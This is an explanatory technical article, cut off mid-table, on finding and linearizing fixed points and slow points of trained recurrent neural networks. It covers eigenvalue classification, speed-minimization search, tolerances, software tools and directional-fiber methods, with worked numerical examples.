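# Fixed points, slow points and linearization for analyzing trained recurrent networks

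## What is a fixed point of a recurrent network?

A fixed point of a recurrent neural network is a state that the network's update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. Fixed-point analysis helps explain how a trained recurrent network performs its task. An analyst finds the states where the network stops or nearly stops changing, approximates the update rule near each one with a linear rule, and uses the resulting matrices to infer how the network works. Neuroscientists apply this analysis to networks that model brain circuits, and machine-learning researchers apply it to networks for tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a text.

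A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from each step to the next. The carrier is the state, h, a list of numbers with one entry for each unit (artificial neuron). In the definition that Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, give, the state is the set of variables that determines the future together with the present input, so that nobody needs the full past history. At each step the network computes the next state from the current state and the current input, u:

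h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t))

In a simple and common design, the update function is F(h, u) = tanh(Wh + Bu + b). Each unit adds up the activities of all the units, weighted by one row of the matrix W, then adds its weighted inputs and a constant bias. It passes the sum through tanh, an S-shaped function whose values lie between −1 and 1. Another set of weights turns the state into an output. Gated designs such as the long short-term memory network have a more elaborate F, but the equation above still describes them. In continuous-time models, the trained rule gives the state's rate of change, dx/dt, instead of the next state.

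Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match their targets, and the weights then stay constant. A researcher can read every weight and still not know how the network works. Sussillo and Barak point out in *Opening the Black Box* (2013) that a training algorithm specifies which function the network should perform but not how. They contrast such networks with models that a researcher builds around a known mechanism. The weights are hard to interpret partly because there are so many of them, since 1,000 fully connected units have a million recurrent weights. The tanh nonlinearity makes them harder still to interpret. A weight into a unit near its ceiling of 1 has almost no effect, while the same weight has a large effect when the unit is near 0. A weight's effect therefore depends on the network's state, which depends on the other weights and all earlier inputs.

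### Constant input and the kinds of fixed point

The problem is easier when the input is constant. The term Bu is then also constant, so Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, fold it into the bias. The next state then depends only on the current state. Each constant input gives a different system. For example, a network that reads the letters a and b follows one set of dynamics during a run of a's and another during a run of b's.

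In such a system, a fixed point is a state h* that satisfies h* = F(h*, u*), where u* is the constant input. In continuous time, the condition is dx/dt = 0. A network that starts exactly at h* stays there. If all nearby states converge to h*, it is an attractor, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that converge to it. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) describes stable fixed points as the simplest model of memory, because the state persists and small disturbances die out.

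A repeller pushes nearby states away in every direction. A saddle attracts states along some directions and repels them along others. Similarly, a ball can roll down a ridge to a mountain pass, then down into one of the two valleys on either side. Sussillo and Barak single out saddles with only one repelling direction. Such a saddle can draw in a large volume of states and send them to two different attractors, so it acts as a decision point between two outcomes.

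An attractor can also be larger than a point. A line attractor is a curve of fixed or very slow states that draws in nearby states. The network's state hardly moves along the curve by itself, so its position there can store a graded quantity such as a running total. Seung, in *Learning Continuous Attractors in Recurrent Networks* (1997), argued for using continuous attractors to store memories of an object that can vary continuously. A limit cycle is a closed loop that the state travels around repeatedly, which makes it suitable for rhythmic output.

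### A network with one unit

The smallest useful example has a single unit, no input and a self-connection of weight 2:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t))

The fixed points are the solutions of h = tanh(2h), which are 0 and approximately 0.957 and −0.957. Starting at 0.1, the state moves through 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936 and 0.954 as it approaches 0.957. Starting at −0.1, it moves through the same values with minus signs. Every positive starting value, however small, leads to 0.957 and every negative one leads to −0.957, so 0 is the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

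The slope of the update function explains this. One step multiplies a small deviation from a fixed point h* by roughly the slope there, which for this unit is 2(1 − h*²). At 0 the slope is 2, so small deviations roughly double at each step and the point repels. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, so each step removes about 83% of the deviation.

The unit stores one bit, the sign of its state. An input u(t) added to the sum can change that bit: h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t)). A unit at rest at −0.957 crosses to the positive side if a one-step pulse exceeds about 1.915, and it stays there after the pulse ends. After a weaker pulse, the state returns to −0.957. If u instead stays at 1, the update has only one fixed point, near 0.995, and the unit cannot store a bit. Because the fixed points depend on the input, interpreting one requires knowing the input at which it was found.

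With a self-weight of −2, the only fixed point is 0, where the slope is −2. The state jumps back and forth across 0 and eventually alternates between 0.957 and −0.957, the discrete-time counterpart of a limit cycle. Wiles and Elman worked through similar one-unit examples, with positive and negative self-weights, before turning to the larger network they wanted to explain.

### Jacobian, eigenvalues and time constants

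With many units, a matrix takes the place of the slope. The recurrent Jacobian, J, holds the derivatives of the update with respect to the state: the entry in row i and column j is the change in the next value of unit i per unit of change in the present value of unit j. For the tanh network at a fixed point, that entry is (1 − h*ᵢ²)Wᵢⱼ, the weight times the local slope of the receiving unit. The input Jacobian, K, holds the derivatives with respect to the input. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, combine the two in the linearization around a fixed point:

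h(t+1) − h* ≈ J(h(t) − h*) + K(u(t) − u*)

An eigenvector of J is a direction v that J stretches, shrinks or reverses without turning it, so that Jv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. After k steps with constant input, a deviation along v is λᵏ times its original size. A network of N units has N eigenvalues and usually N independent eigenvectors, which are patterns of activity also called modes. Near the fixed point, each mode can then be analyzed separately, as simply as a one-unit network. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes a rotation that grows or shrinks.

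In discrete time, each step multiplies the deviation along a mode by λ, so the mode grows if |λ| > 1 and decays if |λ| < 1. In continuous time, the deviation follows e^(λt), so the mode grows if the real part of λ is positive and decays if it is negative.

| | Discrete time | Continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| Mode decays | size of λ below 1 | real part of λ negative |
| Mode grows | size of λ above 1 | real part of λ positive |
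| Border case | size exactly 1 | real part exactly 0 |
| Time constant | −1/ln(size of λ) steps | −1/(real part of λ) |

A fixed point is an attractor if every mode decays, a repeller if every mode grows, and a saddle if some modes decay and others grow. Confusing the discrete-time and continuous-time conventions can reverse the answer. For example, an eigenvalue of 0.5 means decay in discrete time but growth in continuous time.

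The time constant τ is the time a deviation takes to shrink to 1/e, about 37%, of its starting size. In discrete time, |λ|^τ = 1/e, so τ = −1/ln|λ|. The slope of 0.17 in the one-unit network gives a time constant of about 0.56 steps, so a small disturbance dies out almost at once. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives 9.5 steps, 0.99 gives 99.5, and 0.999 gives about 1,000, so a small change in an eigenvalue near 1 greatly changes how long the memory of a disturbance lasts. At exactly 1 the time constant is infinite, as it is along a perfect line attractor. Above 1 the formula gives a negative number, and its absolute value is the time a deviation takes to grow by a factor of e, which is 1.44 steps for λ = 2.

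### The Hartman–Grobman theorem

A linearization keeps only the first-order terms of the update. By the Hartman–Grobman theorem, it still has the right qualitative behaviour near a fixed point that is hyperbolic, meaning that no eigenvalue lies exactly on the border between decay and growth. (In discrete time, no eigenvalue may be zero either, so that the update is reversible near the point.) Under these conditions, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates turns the paths of the real system into the paths of its linearization within some region around the fixed point.

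One can draw the linear paths on a rubber sheet and stretch it, without tearing or folding, until they match the network's true paths. An attractor in the linear approximation is therefore also an attractor in the network, and a saddle remains a saddle with the same number of repelling directions. The theorem does not give the size of the region where this match holds, and the stretching can change distances. It also does not cover a perfect line attractor, whose eigenvalue along the line is on the border between stable and unstable. Smith and colleagues cite the theorem as theoretical support for fixed-point analysis and add that points it does not cover have not seemed to cause major trouble in practice.

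### From two units to a thousand

Researchers were applying these ideas to trained networks by the early 1990s. In *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers* (1991), Pollack trained networks to recognize strings of symbols and saw a small weight adjustment cause a bifurcation, a qualitative change in the network's long-run behaviour. In *Phase-Space Learning* (1994), Tsung and Cottrell treated training as matching vector fields. A vector field assigns each state an arrow that shows where the state goes next. They trained a network to hold four separate limit cycles, one in each quadrant of a plane. Its vector field also had five unstable fixed points. The state stayed in the basin of one cycle until an outside push moved it to another.

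A finite-state machine is an abstract device with a finite list of states and a rule for moving among them. Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* that a network that robustly performs the same computation as a finite-state machine must divide its state space into separate regions that mirror the states of the smallest such machine. A corollary is that networks with noise in their state can perform only finite-state computation. The corollary's original proof contained an error, which Casey corrected in 1998 in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*.

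No finite-state machine can count without limit, which made counting an attractive test. Wiles and Elman trained 20 networks with two hidden units each to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 11. To predict the end of a string, a network must in effect count the a's. The best network succeeded up to n = 18. Both units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected to find one whose activity rose with every a.

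*Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting* (Rodriguez and Wiles, 1997) describes a one-variable counter that represents the count by the variable's distance from a fixed point at 1. Each input *a* halves that distance and each *b* doubles it. Three *a*'s take the variable from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and three *b*'s bring it back through 0.75 and 0.5 to 0. Each *b* undoes one *a* because the contraction factor ½ and the expansion factor 2 cancel.

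Paul Rodriguez looked for the same cancellation in trained networks. In *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), a technical report, he linearized four two-unit networks separately under each symbol and compared the largest eigenvalues:

| Longest n correct | λ under a | λ under b | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| 16 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
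| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

In the two networks that went beyond the training strings, the product is close to 1. The minus signs mean that the state changes sides of the fixed point at each step, which is the oscillation that had surprised Wiles and Elman. The network that reached 8 had no repelling point under b, so Rodriguez used its slowest state there instead. Matching rates were not enough, because the switch from a to b also has to put the state in the right place. In the network that reached 16, the attractor for a lies almost on the line along which the saddle for b attracts. Four networks are a small sample, but the eigenvalues account for the limit on counting. At a rate of 0.7095 per symbol, sixteen a's shrink the distance from the fixed point to about 0.4% of its starting value, and any noise of that size erases the count, in keeping with Casey's corollary. *A recurrent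 neural network that learns to count* (Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman, 1999) is the journal account of the counting work.

The state of a two-unit network can be plotted in two dimensions, where an analyst can see the fixed points. Wiles and Elman had already called larger networks a major challenge. Running a network forward until it settles finds attractors, and running it backward finds repellers, but neither finds saddles. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak proposed using a numerical optimizer to search for states of minimal speed, then linearizing around each one. The search finds all three kinds of fixed point, along with points that are slow but not fixed. They hypothesized that the points near a network's usual paths would reveal how it computes.

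In one test, Sussillo and Barak used a network of 1,000 units that had to remember the sign of the latest pulse on each of three input lines, which makes eight possible memories. The search found eight attractors, one for each memory. Saddles with a single repelling direction lay between them. When Sussillo and Barak increased the strength of an input pulse in small increments, the state moved closer to one of these saddles and then crossed to the other memory.

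## How are fixed points found by minimizing speed?

A simulation almost never arrives at a saddle, so Sussillo and Barak needed a way to search for saddles. If a saddle in a network of 1,000 units has one repelling direction, the states that converge to it form a 999-dimensional surface. This surface has no volume in the 1,000-dimensional space, so a randomly chosen starting state misses it. Even a state on the surface soon leaves it, because rounding errors add a tiny deviation along the repelling direction that grows at every step. Running the network backward makes the repelling direction attract, but it also makes the other 999 directions repel. Many discrete-time networks cannot run backward, because two different states can lead to the same next state.

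Simulation is enough to find the fixed points when all of them are attracting. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines a Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that updates its state many times while it classifies one image. The largest eigenvalue of the Jacobian had a magnitude below 1 at every fixed point (median 0.15, maximum 0.95), so all of them were attracting. Runs that began at random states, or at states taken from other images, ended at the same fixed point. An untrained copy also had only attracting fixed points, so the attraction comes from the architecture rather than training.

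Networks that choose among several outcomes usually have saddles too. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) describes small networks trained to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven kinds, such as asking for the weather or for music. In one network of ten units, they found 5 attractors and 16 saddles. Forward simulation would have revealed at most the attractors.

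### The speed function and its gradient

Sussillo and Barak turned the search into a minimization problem. Let g be the network's velocity at a given state, with the input held constant: g = F(h,u) − h in discrete time, and g = dx/dt in continuous time. The speed function is half the squared length of the velocity:

q = ½|g|² = ½(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_N²)

The function q has the same formula as the kinetic energy of an object of unit mass. It is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else, whether the fixed point attracts or repels. An optimizer minimizing q can therefore settle at a saddle as well as at an attractor. The optimizer changes the state and keeps the weights fixed, and its path through state space is usually not one the network would follow.

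To move downhill, the optimizer needs the gradient of q. By the chain rule, the derivative of q with respect to the activity of unit i is the sum over k of gₖ ∂gₖ/∂hᵢ. In matrix form:

∇q = Aᵀg

Here A is the Jacobian of the velocity, with ∂gₖ/∂hᵢ in row k and column i, and Aᵀ is its transpose. In discrete time A = J − I, where J is the recurrent Jacobian and I is the identity matrix. In continuous time A is the Jacobian itself. The gradient can vanish in three ways:

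- The velocity g is zero. The state is a fixed point, and q has its lowest possible value.
- Every entry of A is zero. All N² derivatives have to vanish at the same state, which is unlikely in a large network.
- Neither g nor A is zero, but Aᵀ maps g to zero. This requires A to have a zero eigenvalue, which in discrete time means that J has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Sussillo and Barak found that most local minima of q above zero arise this way.

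A search can therefore converge properly to a slow point that is not fixed, and only the final value of q distinguishes such a point from a fixed point.

Optimizers need fewer steps if they also use the curvature of q, which its matrix of second derivatives describes:

∇²q = AᵀA + Σₖ gₖ∇²gₖ

The Gauss–Newton approximation keeps AᵀA and drops the sum, so it requires only first derivatives, which the gradient uses anyway. The approximation improves as the search nears a fixed point, because every term in the sum contains a component of the velocity, which approaches zero there. Each step δ solves AᵀAδ = −Aᵀg. If A is invertible, the solution is δ = −A⁻¹g, which is Newton's method for solving g = 0. Sussillo and Barak supplied q, its gradient and AᵀA to a standard MATLAB optimizer.

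### A saddle in two dimensions

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the method with a continuous-time system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The second rate is zero when x₂ = x₁/2, and the first is zero when x₂ = 0 or x₁ = ±1. The fixed points are therefore (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The Jacobian has the rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (½, −1). At the origin the rows are (0, 1) and (½, −1), and the eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0. They are about 0.37 and −1.37, so the origin is a saddle. At each of the other two points, both eigenvalues are −1, so those points are attractors.

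At the starting state (0.3, 0.1), the velocity is (0.091, 0.050), so a simulation moves away from the origin and ends at the attractor (1, ½). The gradient of q there is about (0.020, 0.033), so gradient descent shrinks both coordinates and ends at the saddle at the origin. Gauss–Newton gets there quickly, with the first step landing near (−0.046, −0.023) and the second near (0.0002, 0.0001).

Descent can stop at the saddle because AᵀA never has a negative eigenvalue. At the origin its eigenvalues are about 2.13 and 0.12, so q rises in every direction, although the dynamics repel along one of them. This 18-fold difference makes plain gradient descent slow along the flatter direction. Minimizing q is much harder in large networks with long memories, where a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.999 contributes a curvature of about (0.001)², or one millionth, while a fast mode contributes about 1.

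The gradient of q also vanishes near (0.64, 0.23), although the velocity there is (0.14, 0.08). At this point A has a zero eigenvalue, and its transpose maps the velocity to zero. The point is a pass on a ridge of q, not a minimum. The ridge separates starting states from which descent reaches the saddle from those that lead to (1, ½), so the result of a search depends on where it starts. Sussillo and Barak started several descents from simulated paths that ran close to the saddle, and two of the descents reached it.

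### The search procedure

For a trained network, a typical search has seven steps:

1. Run the network on ordinary trials and record its states.
2. Draw starting states at random from the record, and optionally add noise to them.
3. Hold the input constant and minimize q from each starting state.
4. Discard the results whose q exceeds a tolerance.
5. Merge results that lie closer together than a set distance.
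6. Discard results that lie far from the states the network visits.
7. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and classify the point by its eigenvalues.

Starting states drawn at random from recorded activity come mostly from places where the network spends a long time. Few come from quick transitions, even though these may pass closest to the saddles. An analyst can correct for this by including states from every kind of transition. The number of starting states varies greatly between studies. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used more than 25,000. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, used six for each of two rhythms in a network of 100 units: the average state during the rhythm and five slightly perturbed copies. All six converged to the same point, which suggests that no other fixed point lies close by but leaves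 the rest of the state space unexplored.

Noise spreads the starting states beyond the paths the network follows. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of N units moves the state by about σ√N, so the same σ moves it farther in a larger network. With 1,000 units and σ = 0.1, the distance is about 3.2. With too much noise, the search finds fixed points in regions the network never visits during its task.

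The optimizer may also stop before it reaches a fixed point. RNNToolkit, a library for networks written in PyTorch, uses the Adam optimizer with a default learning rate of 0.0001 and at most 5,000 steps. Adam typically changes each variable by no more than about the learning rate per step, so a unit's activity can change by roughly 0.5 in total. Reaching a fixed point farther than that from the starting state requires a higher learning rate or more steps.

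BrainPy, a Python library for modelling brain dynamics, has a tutorial called *Dynamical system analysis for RNN* that gives an example of an unfinished search. The tutorial trains 64 rectified units on a perceptual decision task and then starts the search from 2,200 states. After 10,000 steps, the average loss was 0.0036, which is 36 times the tolerance, and it was still falling. Only 157 of the 2,200 results met the tolerance. Merging reduced them to 69, and removing outliers left 66. Many of the 2,043 rejected searches may have needed more steps.

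The right merging distance depends on the tolerance. If a search stops at a distance d from a fixed point along a mode with eigenvalue λ, the remaining speed is |1 − λ|d, so d = √(2q)/|1 − λ|. For q = 10⁻¹² and λ = 0.99, the error in position is about 0.00014. For λ = 0.999 it is about 0.0014, which exceeds the common merging distance of 0.001, so one fixed point can appear in the results several times. A merging distance that is too large can combine an attractor with a nearby saddle. Along a line attractor, the number of points left after merging depends mostly on the merging distance and the number of starting states.

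Software packages use two rules for removing outliers. RNNToolkit computes the centre of the starting states and their average distance from it, then drops any result more than ten times that distance from the centre. BrainPy drops any result whose nearest neighbour is farther away than a threshold. Google's *Source code for renn.rnn.fixed_points* (2020) has the same rule but leaves it off by default. The nearest-neighbour rule suits a line attractor, where every point has close neighbours, but it can delete a lone saddle. If it runs after merging, it can also delete all the well-separated attractors of a network that stores discrete memories.

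Classification of a fixed point is least reliable when an eigenvalue of the Jacobian has magnitude close to 1, the border between decay and growth. A small error in the point's position changes the Jacobian slightly, which can move an eigenvalue from 0.999 to 1.001 and make an attractor look like a saddle. Repeating the search with a stricter tolerance shows whether the classification changes.

### Tolerances

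Published tolerances differ by more than 27 orders of magnitude, and they can differ even within one paper. *JEDI* (2026), which presents a method for inferring neural dynamics, uses 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. The last column of the table gives each tolerance as a speed, which is the distance that a state just inside the tolerance moves in one time step, or per unit of time for Sussillo and Barak's continuous-time networks.

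| Source | Quantity minimized | Tolerance | Speed at the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sussillo and Barak, flip-flop | half the sum of squares | 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| *JEDI*, memory task | sum of squares | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Yamaguti and Nakamura | sum of squares | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ |
| *JEDI*, motor cortex | sum of squares | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues | half the sum of squares | 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
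| Sussillo and Barak, slow points | half the sum of squares | up to 10⁻⁴ | 0.014 |
| BrainPy tutorial | mean of squares | 10⁻⁴ | 0.08 |

The last two rows have the same tolerance, but the speeds differ by a factor of almost six because BrainPy averages the squares over the units. For 64 units, a mean of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to half a sum of 0.0032, the loosest value in the table. A state at that limit moves 0.08 in one step, while the tutorial merges only points that are less than 0.03 apart, so the state and its successor could count as two different fixed points. At that speed, the state would travel almost 1.8 over the 22 steps of a trial.

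Network size matters even when the formula is the same. If every unit changes by the same amount, a sum of squares is 100 times larger in a network of 1,000 units than in one of 10. The scale of the activity also matters, since a speed of 0.01 is small if the memories lie 50 apart and large if they lie 0.05 apart.

The measured speed also depends on the time step. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) minimizes the squared change over one simulation step, which includes a step factor γ. Reducing γ tenfold makes this quantity a hundred times smaller at the same state, although the continuous-time dynamics don't change. In Yamaguti and Nakamura's network, each unit has its own leak rate, the fraction of the way it moves toward its new value at each step. All leak rates are 0.02 at the start of training, which makes a unit's contribution to the sum of squares 2,500 times smaller than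 if it updated fully at every step.

The number format limits how small q can get. In single precision, which RNNToolkit uses by default, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If each of 1,000 units is off by that amount, q is 1.8 × 10⁻¹², which is above the default tolerance of 10⁻¹². A tolerance near 10⁻³⁰ requires double precision.

A looser tolerance is sometimes better. Sussillo and Barak used 10⁻¹⁰ when they approximated a 100-unit network by linear systems around 2,000 slow points. They describe this value as a compromise, because a lower one would have improved each linear approximation but covered less of the region where the network stores its memory. To find the best minima in the same network, they set the optimizer's tolerance to 10⁻²⁷. The two best points reached about 10⁻²¹, and Sussillo and Barak acknowledge that even these might be slow points instead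 of true fixed points.

Some studies set no absolute limit on q. In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 states from each memory phase of a task, minimized q from each one and computed eigenvalues at the 100 slowest results. This rule gives every network the same number of points, which makes averages easy to compare. But it returns 100 points even from a network with no fixed point, so studies that use it need to report the q values with the eigenvalues.

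A paper that uses this method should give the exact formula for q, including any factor of ½ and whether it sums or averages over units. It should also state the number of units, the time step, the number format and the constant input. For the search, it should report the number of starting states, the share that passed the tolerance, the merging distance and the outlier rule. The most useful figure is the speed at each reported point as a fraction of the network's typical speed during a trial, because this ratio does not depend on the factor of ½ or the units of activity. Multiplying the speed at a point by the length of a trial gives a rough estimate of how far the state would drift during the trial.

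### Software

Early implementations contained hand-written derivatives for one type of network, which made gated networks cumbersome to analyze. *FixedPointFinder* (Golub and Sussillo, 2018) instead uses automatic differentiation, which computes exact derivatives from the code that defines the network, so it can handle simple tanh networks, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) and custom designs. It accepts either one constant input for all searches or a separate input for each starting state, and it returns the Jacobians along with the points it finds.

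| Tool | Framework | Optimization | Default limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixedPointFinder | PyTorch, TensorFlow | joint or sequential | stops at 10⁻¹² |
| RNNToolkit | PyTorch | joint | stops at 10⁻¹², no filter on q |
| BrainPy | JAX | joint, or a separate solver for each start | filter at 10⁻⁵ on the mean of squares |
| canns | JAX and BrainPy | joint or sequential | stops at 10⁻¹², filter at 10⁻⁸ |

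Joint optimization minimizes the average of q over all starting states at once, which uses a graphics processor efficiently. The searches do not interfere with one another, because the gradient for each state depends only on that state, but they share a learning rate and a stopping rule. Google's code, for instance, stops when the average falls below the tolerance, so a few fast-moving states can remain among many slow ones. Sequential optimization gives each starting state its own run and stopping point but takes more computing time.

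FixedPointFinder is still usable but somewhat outdated. The project's instructions, reproduced on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, list support for PyTorch and for TensorFlow up to version 2.8. The test suite stopped working after package upgrades in 2022 and 2023. In April 2026, Ecosyste.ms listed the latest code change as 30 July 2024.

RNNToolkit is under active development. It also draws flow fields, which are maps of the velocity in a two-dimensional slice of the state space. Its search handles only networks with a single recurrent layer. The search stops when it reaches a tolerance, but it also returns results that failed to reach it, so users have to filter the results by q. They should recompute q first, because the code evaluates q before the final optimization step but returns the state from after that step.

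The canns package draws 1,024 starting states by default. It merges results within 0.001 of each other and keeps the one with the lowest q. It classifies a point as stable if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1. BrainPy lets users choose between gradient descent and BFGS, a method that builds up an estimate of the curvature from successive gradients. Users can also replace the loss function, which allows them to minimize half the sum of squares and report values that match the original definition.

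### The 3-bit flip-flop

Sussillo and Barak illustrated a complete search with a 1,000-unit memory network called a 3-bit flip-flop. Each of its three outputs gives the sign of the latest pulse on the corresponding input line. They trained the network with FORCE learning, which here changed only the output weights. Because the outputs feed back into the network, the training amounted to adding a rank-3 matrix to random recurrent weights.

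Each of the eight memories can change in any one of its three bits, which makes 24 transitions. Sussillo and Barak simulated the transitions and drew 600 states at random from the resulting paths. They then minimized q with the inputs switched off, because they wanted to know how the network behaves between pulses. The search found 26 distinct fixed points:

| Repelling directions | Fixed points | Role |
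|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | attractors, one for each memory |
| 1 | 16 | saddles between memories |
| 4 | 2 | no obvious role |

The eight memories correspond to the corners of a cube whose 12 edges join memories that differ in one bit. There are more saddles than edges, and some pairs of attractors have more than one saddle between them. Sussillo and Barak contrast this with networks designed to store eight patterns, which have no such redundant saddles. Paths that started next to the two points with four repelling directions appeared to connect three memories each, but the network did not seem to use them.

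Golub and Sussillo repeated the analysis on an LSTM with 16 units. This network had a different architecture from the first and about a sixtieth as many units. An LSTM's state includes a second set of values, the cell state, so their search covered 32 numbers. They again found eight attractors, one for each memory, with saddles between them. In both networks, the search found only the saddles that some starting state happened to reach, so it may have missed others.

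## Can every fixed point be found?

Minimizing q from sampled states is not guaranteed to find every fixed point, because each descent finds at most one. If a share p of the possible starting states leads to a particular fixed point, then n random starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, the 600 starts that Sussillo and Barak used for the flip-flop would miss the point 55% of the time, while 10,000 starts would almost never miss it. If no possible starting state leads to the point, extra starts do not help.

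Researchers often restrict the starting states on purpose. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) started from 10,000 states that its networks visited while classifying text. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) also sampled visited states, to find points related to the network's operation.

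A fixed point far from every visited state has little effect on ordinary trials, but it matters for claims about what a network cannot do. For example, an unusual input may leave the network stuck in an attractor that no test trial reaches, and ruling this out requires a complete list of fixed points. Missing a saddle near the usual paths is more serious. An analyst who finds two memories but not the saddle between them knows what the network stores, but not how strong an input must be to switch it from one memory to the other.

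The Poincaré–Hopf theorem from topology can show that a list of fixed points is incomplete. In a continuous-time tanh network, each unit decays toward zero and receives bounded input from the others, so the velocity points inward at every state far enough from the origin. If no fixed point has a zero eigenvalue, the theorem implies that fixed points with an even number of repelling directions outnumber those with an odd number by one. Attractors count as even because they have no repelling directions, so two attractors with a saddle between them that has one repelling direction satisfy the rule.

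The 26 fixed points that Sussillo and Barak found in the flip-flop network do not satisfy the rule. Ten of them have an even number of repelling directions (the eight attractors, which have none, and two points with four), while 16 have an odd number. The network must therefore have at least seven more fixed points. This does not contradict their account of how a pulse changes a memory, which relies on the attractors and on saddles close to the network's paths. The rule also cannot prove that a list is complete, because omitting both an attractor and a saddle with one repelling direction leaves the difference between the even and odd counts unchanged.

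### Directional fibers

Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, describe a search that follows a curve from one fixed point to the next. The analyst first chooses a direction c in state space. The directional fiber of c is the set of states whose velocity g is parallel to c:

g(h) = αc

α can be any number. The velocity is zero at a fixed point, so the equation holds there with α = 0 for any direction c, and every fixed point lies on every fiber. The equation has N components and N + 1 unknowns (the N activities and α), so its solutions usually form curves. A fixed point occurs wherever α passes through zero along a curve.

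Katz and Reggia use a tanh network without bias, for which g(h) = tanh(Wh) − h. The origin is always a fixed point of this network, so a traversal can start there. Each step moves a short distance θ along the tangent to the curve. Newton's method then corrects the result by solving g(h) = αc while requiring that the new point lie a distance θ ahead, measured along the tangent.

If the step is too long, the correction could land on a different part of the fiber. Katz and Reggia derived a step length that prevents this if W is invertible and the curve has a unique tangent at the current point. They proved that Newton's method then reaches the same point as continuous movement along the curve would. The traversal also cannot reverse direction by accident.

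The proof guarantees that the traversal follows its curve correctly, but a fiber can consist of several separate curves. For example, two independent copies of the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) have nine fixed points together, because each unit has fixed points at −0.957, 0 and 0.957. For c = (1, 0), the fiber contains the states in which the second unit does not change, which form three parallel lines. A traversal from the origin stays on the middle line and finds only the three fixed points there. For c = (1, ½), a single winding curve connects all nine. From the origin, it passes through (0.957, 0), (0.957, −0.957), (0, −0.957) and (−0.957, −0.957) in one direction and through their mirror images in the other. Trying several directions can therefore reveal more fixed points, but no set number of directions is sure to reveal them all.

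Katz and Reggia compared the traversal with a conventional solver that looks for local minima of speed. In one network of 64 units, the traversal found 694 fixed points that the solver missed, and the solver found 476 that the traversal missed. These counts depend on how one handles rounding errors. They rejected a point if its computed velocity exceeded a bound on the rounding error, and merged two points only if every activity agreed to within about 5 × 10⁻⁷. The solver also returned up to 86 borderline points that the velocity test rejected. Even if all of them were real, they would explain less than half of the traversal's lead of 218. Since each method missed hundreds of points, using both gives a more complete list than using either alone.

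### Solving a piecewise-linear network region by region

A complete list is possible for piecewise-linear networks, whose units are rectified: a unit passes on its activity if the activity is positive and passes on zero otherwise. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, analyze networks of this form:

h(t+1) = Sh(t) + W max(h(t), 0) + b

The diagonal matrix S multiplies each unit's own activity, W holds the weights between different units, and b is the bias, including any constant input. A unit is on if its activity is positive and off otherwise. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then max(h, 0) = Dh, and the update is exactly linear for all states with the same on/off pattern:

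h(t+1) = (S + WD)h(t) + b

Setting h(t+1) = h(t) gives one candidate for each pattern:

h* = (I − S − WD)⁻¹b

The candidate is a fixed point only if its signs match the pattern D. Otherwise it lies in a region where a different linear rule applies, and Eisenmann and colleagues call it virtual.

Two units that inhibit each other give a small example:

h₁(t+1) = ½h₁(t) − max(h₂(t), 0) + 1

h₂(t+1) = ½h₂(t) − max(h₁(t), 0) + 1

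If both units are on, a fixed point must satisfy ½h₁ + h₂ = 1 and ½h₂ + h₁ = 1, so both activities are ⅔. They are positive, as the pattern requires. If only unit 1 is on, its equation gives h₁ = 2, and the other then gives h₂ = −2, which again fits. The four patterns give these results:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Candidate | Signs match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | (⅔, ⅔) | yes | saddle, eigenvalues 1.5 and −0.5 |
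| on | off | (2, −2) | yes | attractor, both eigenvalues 0.5 |
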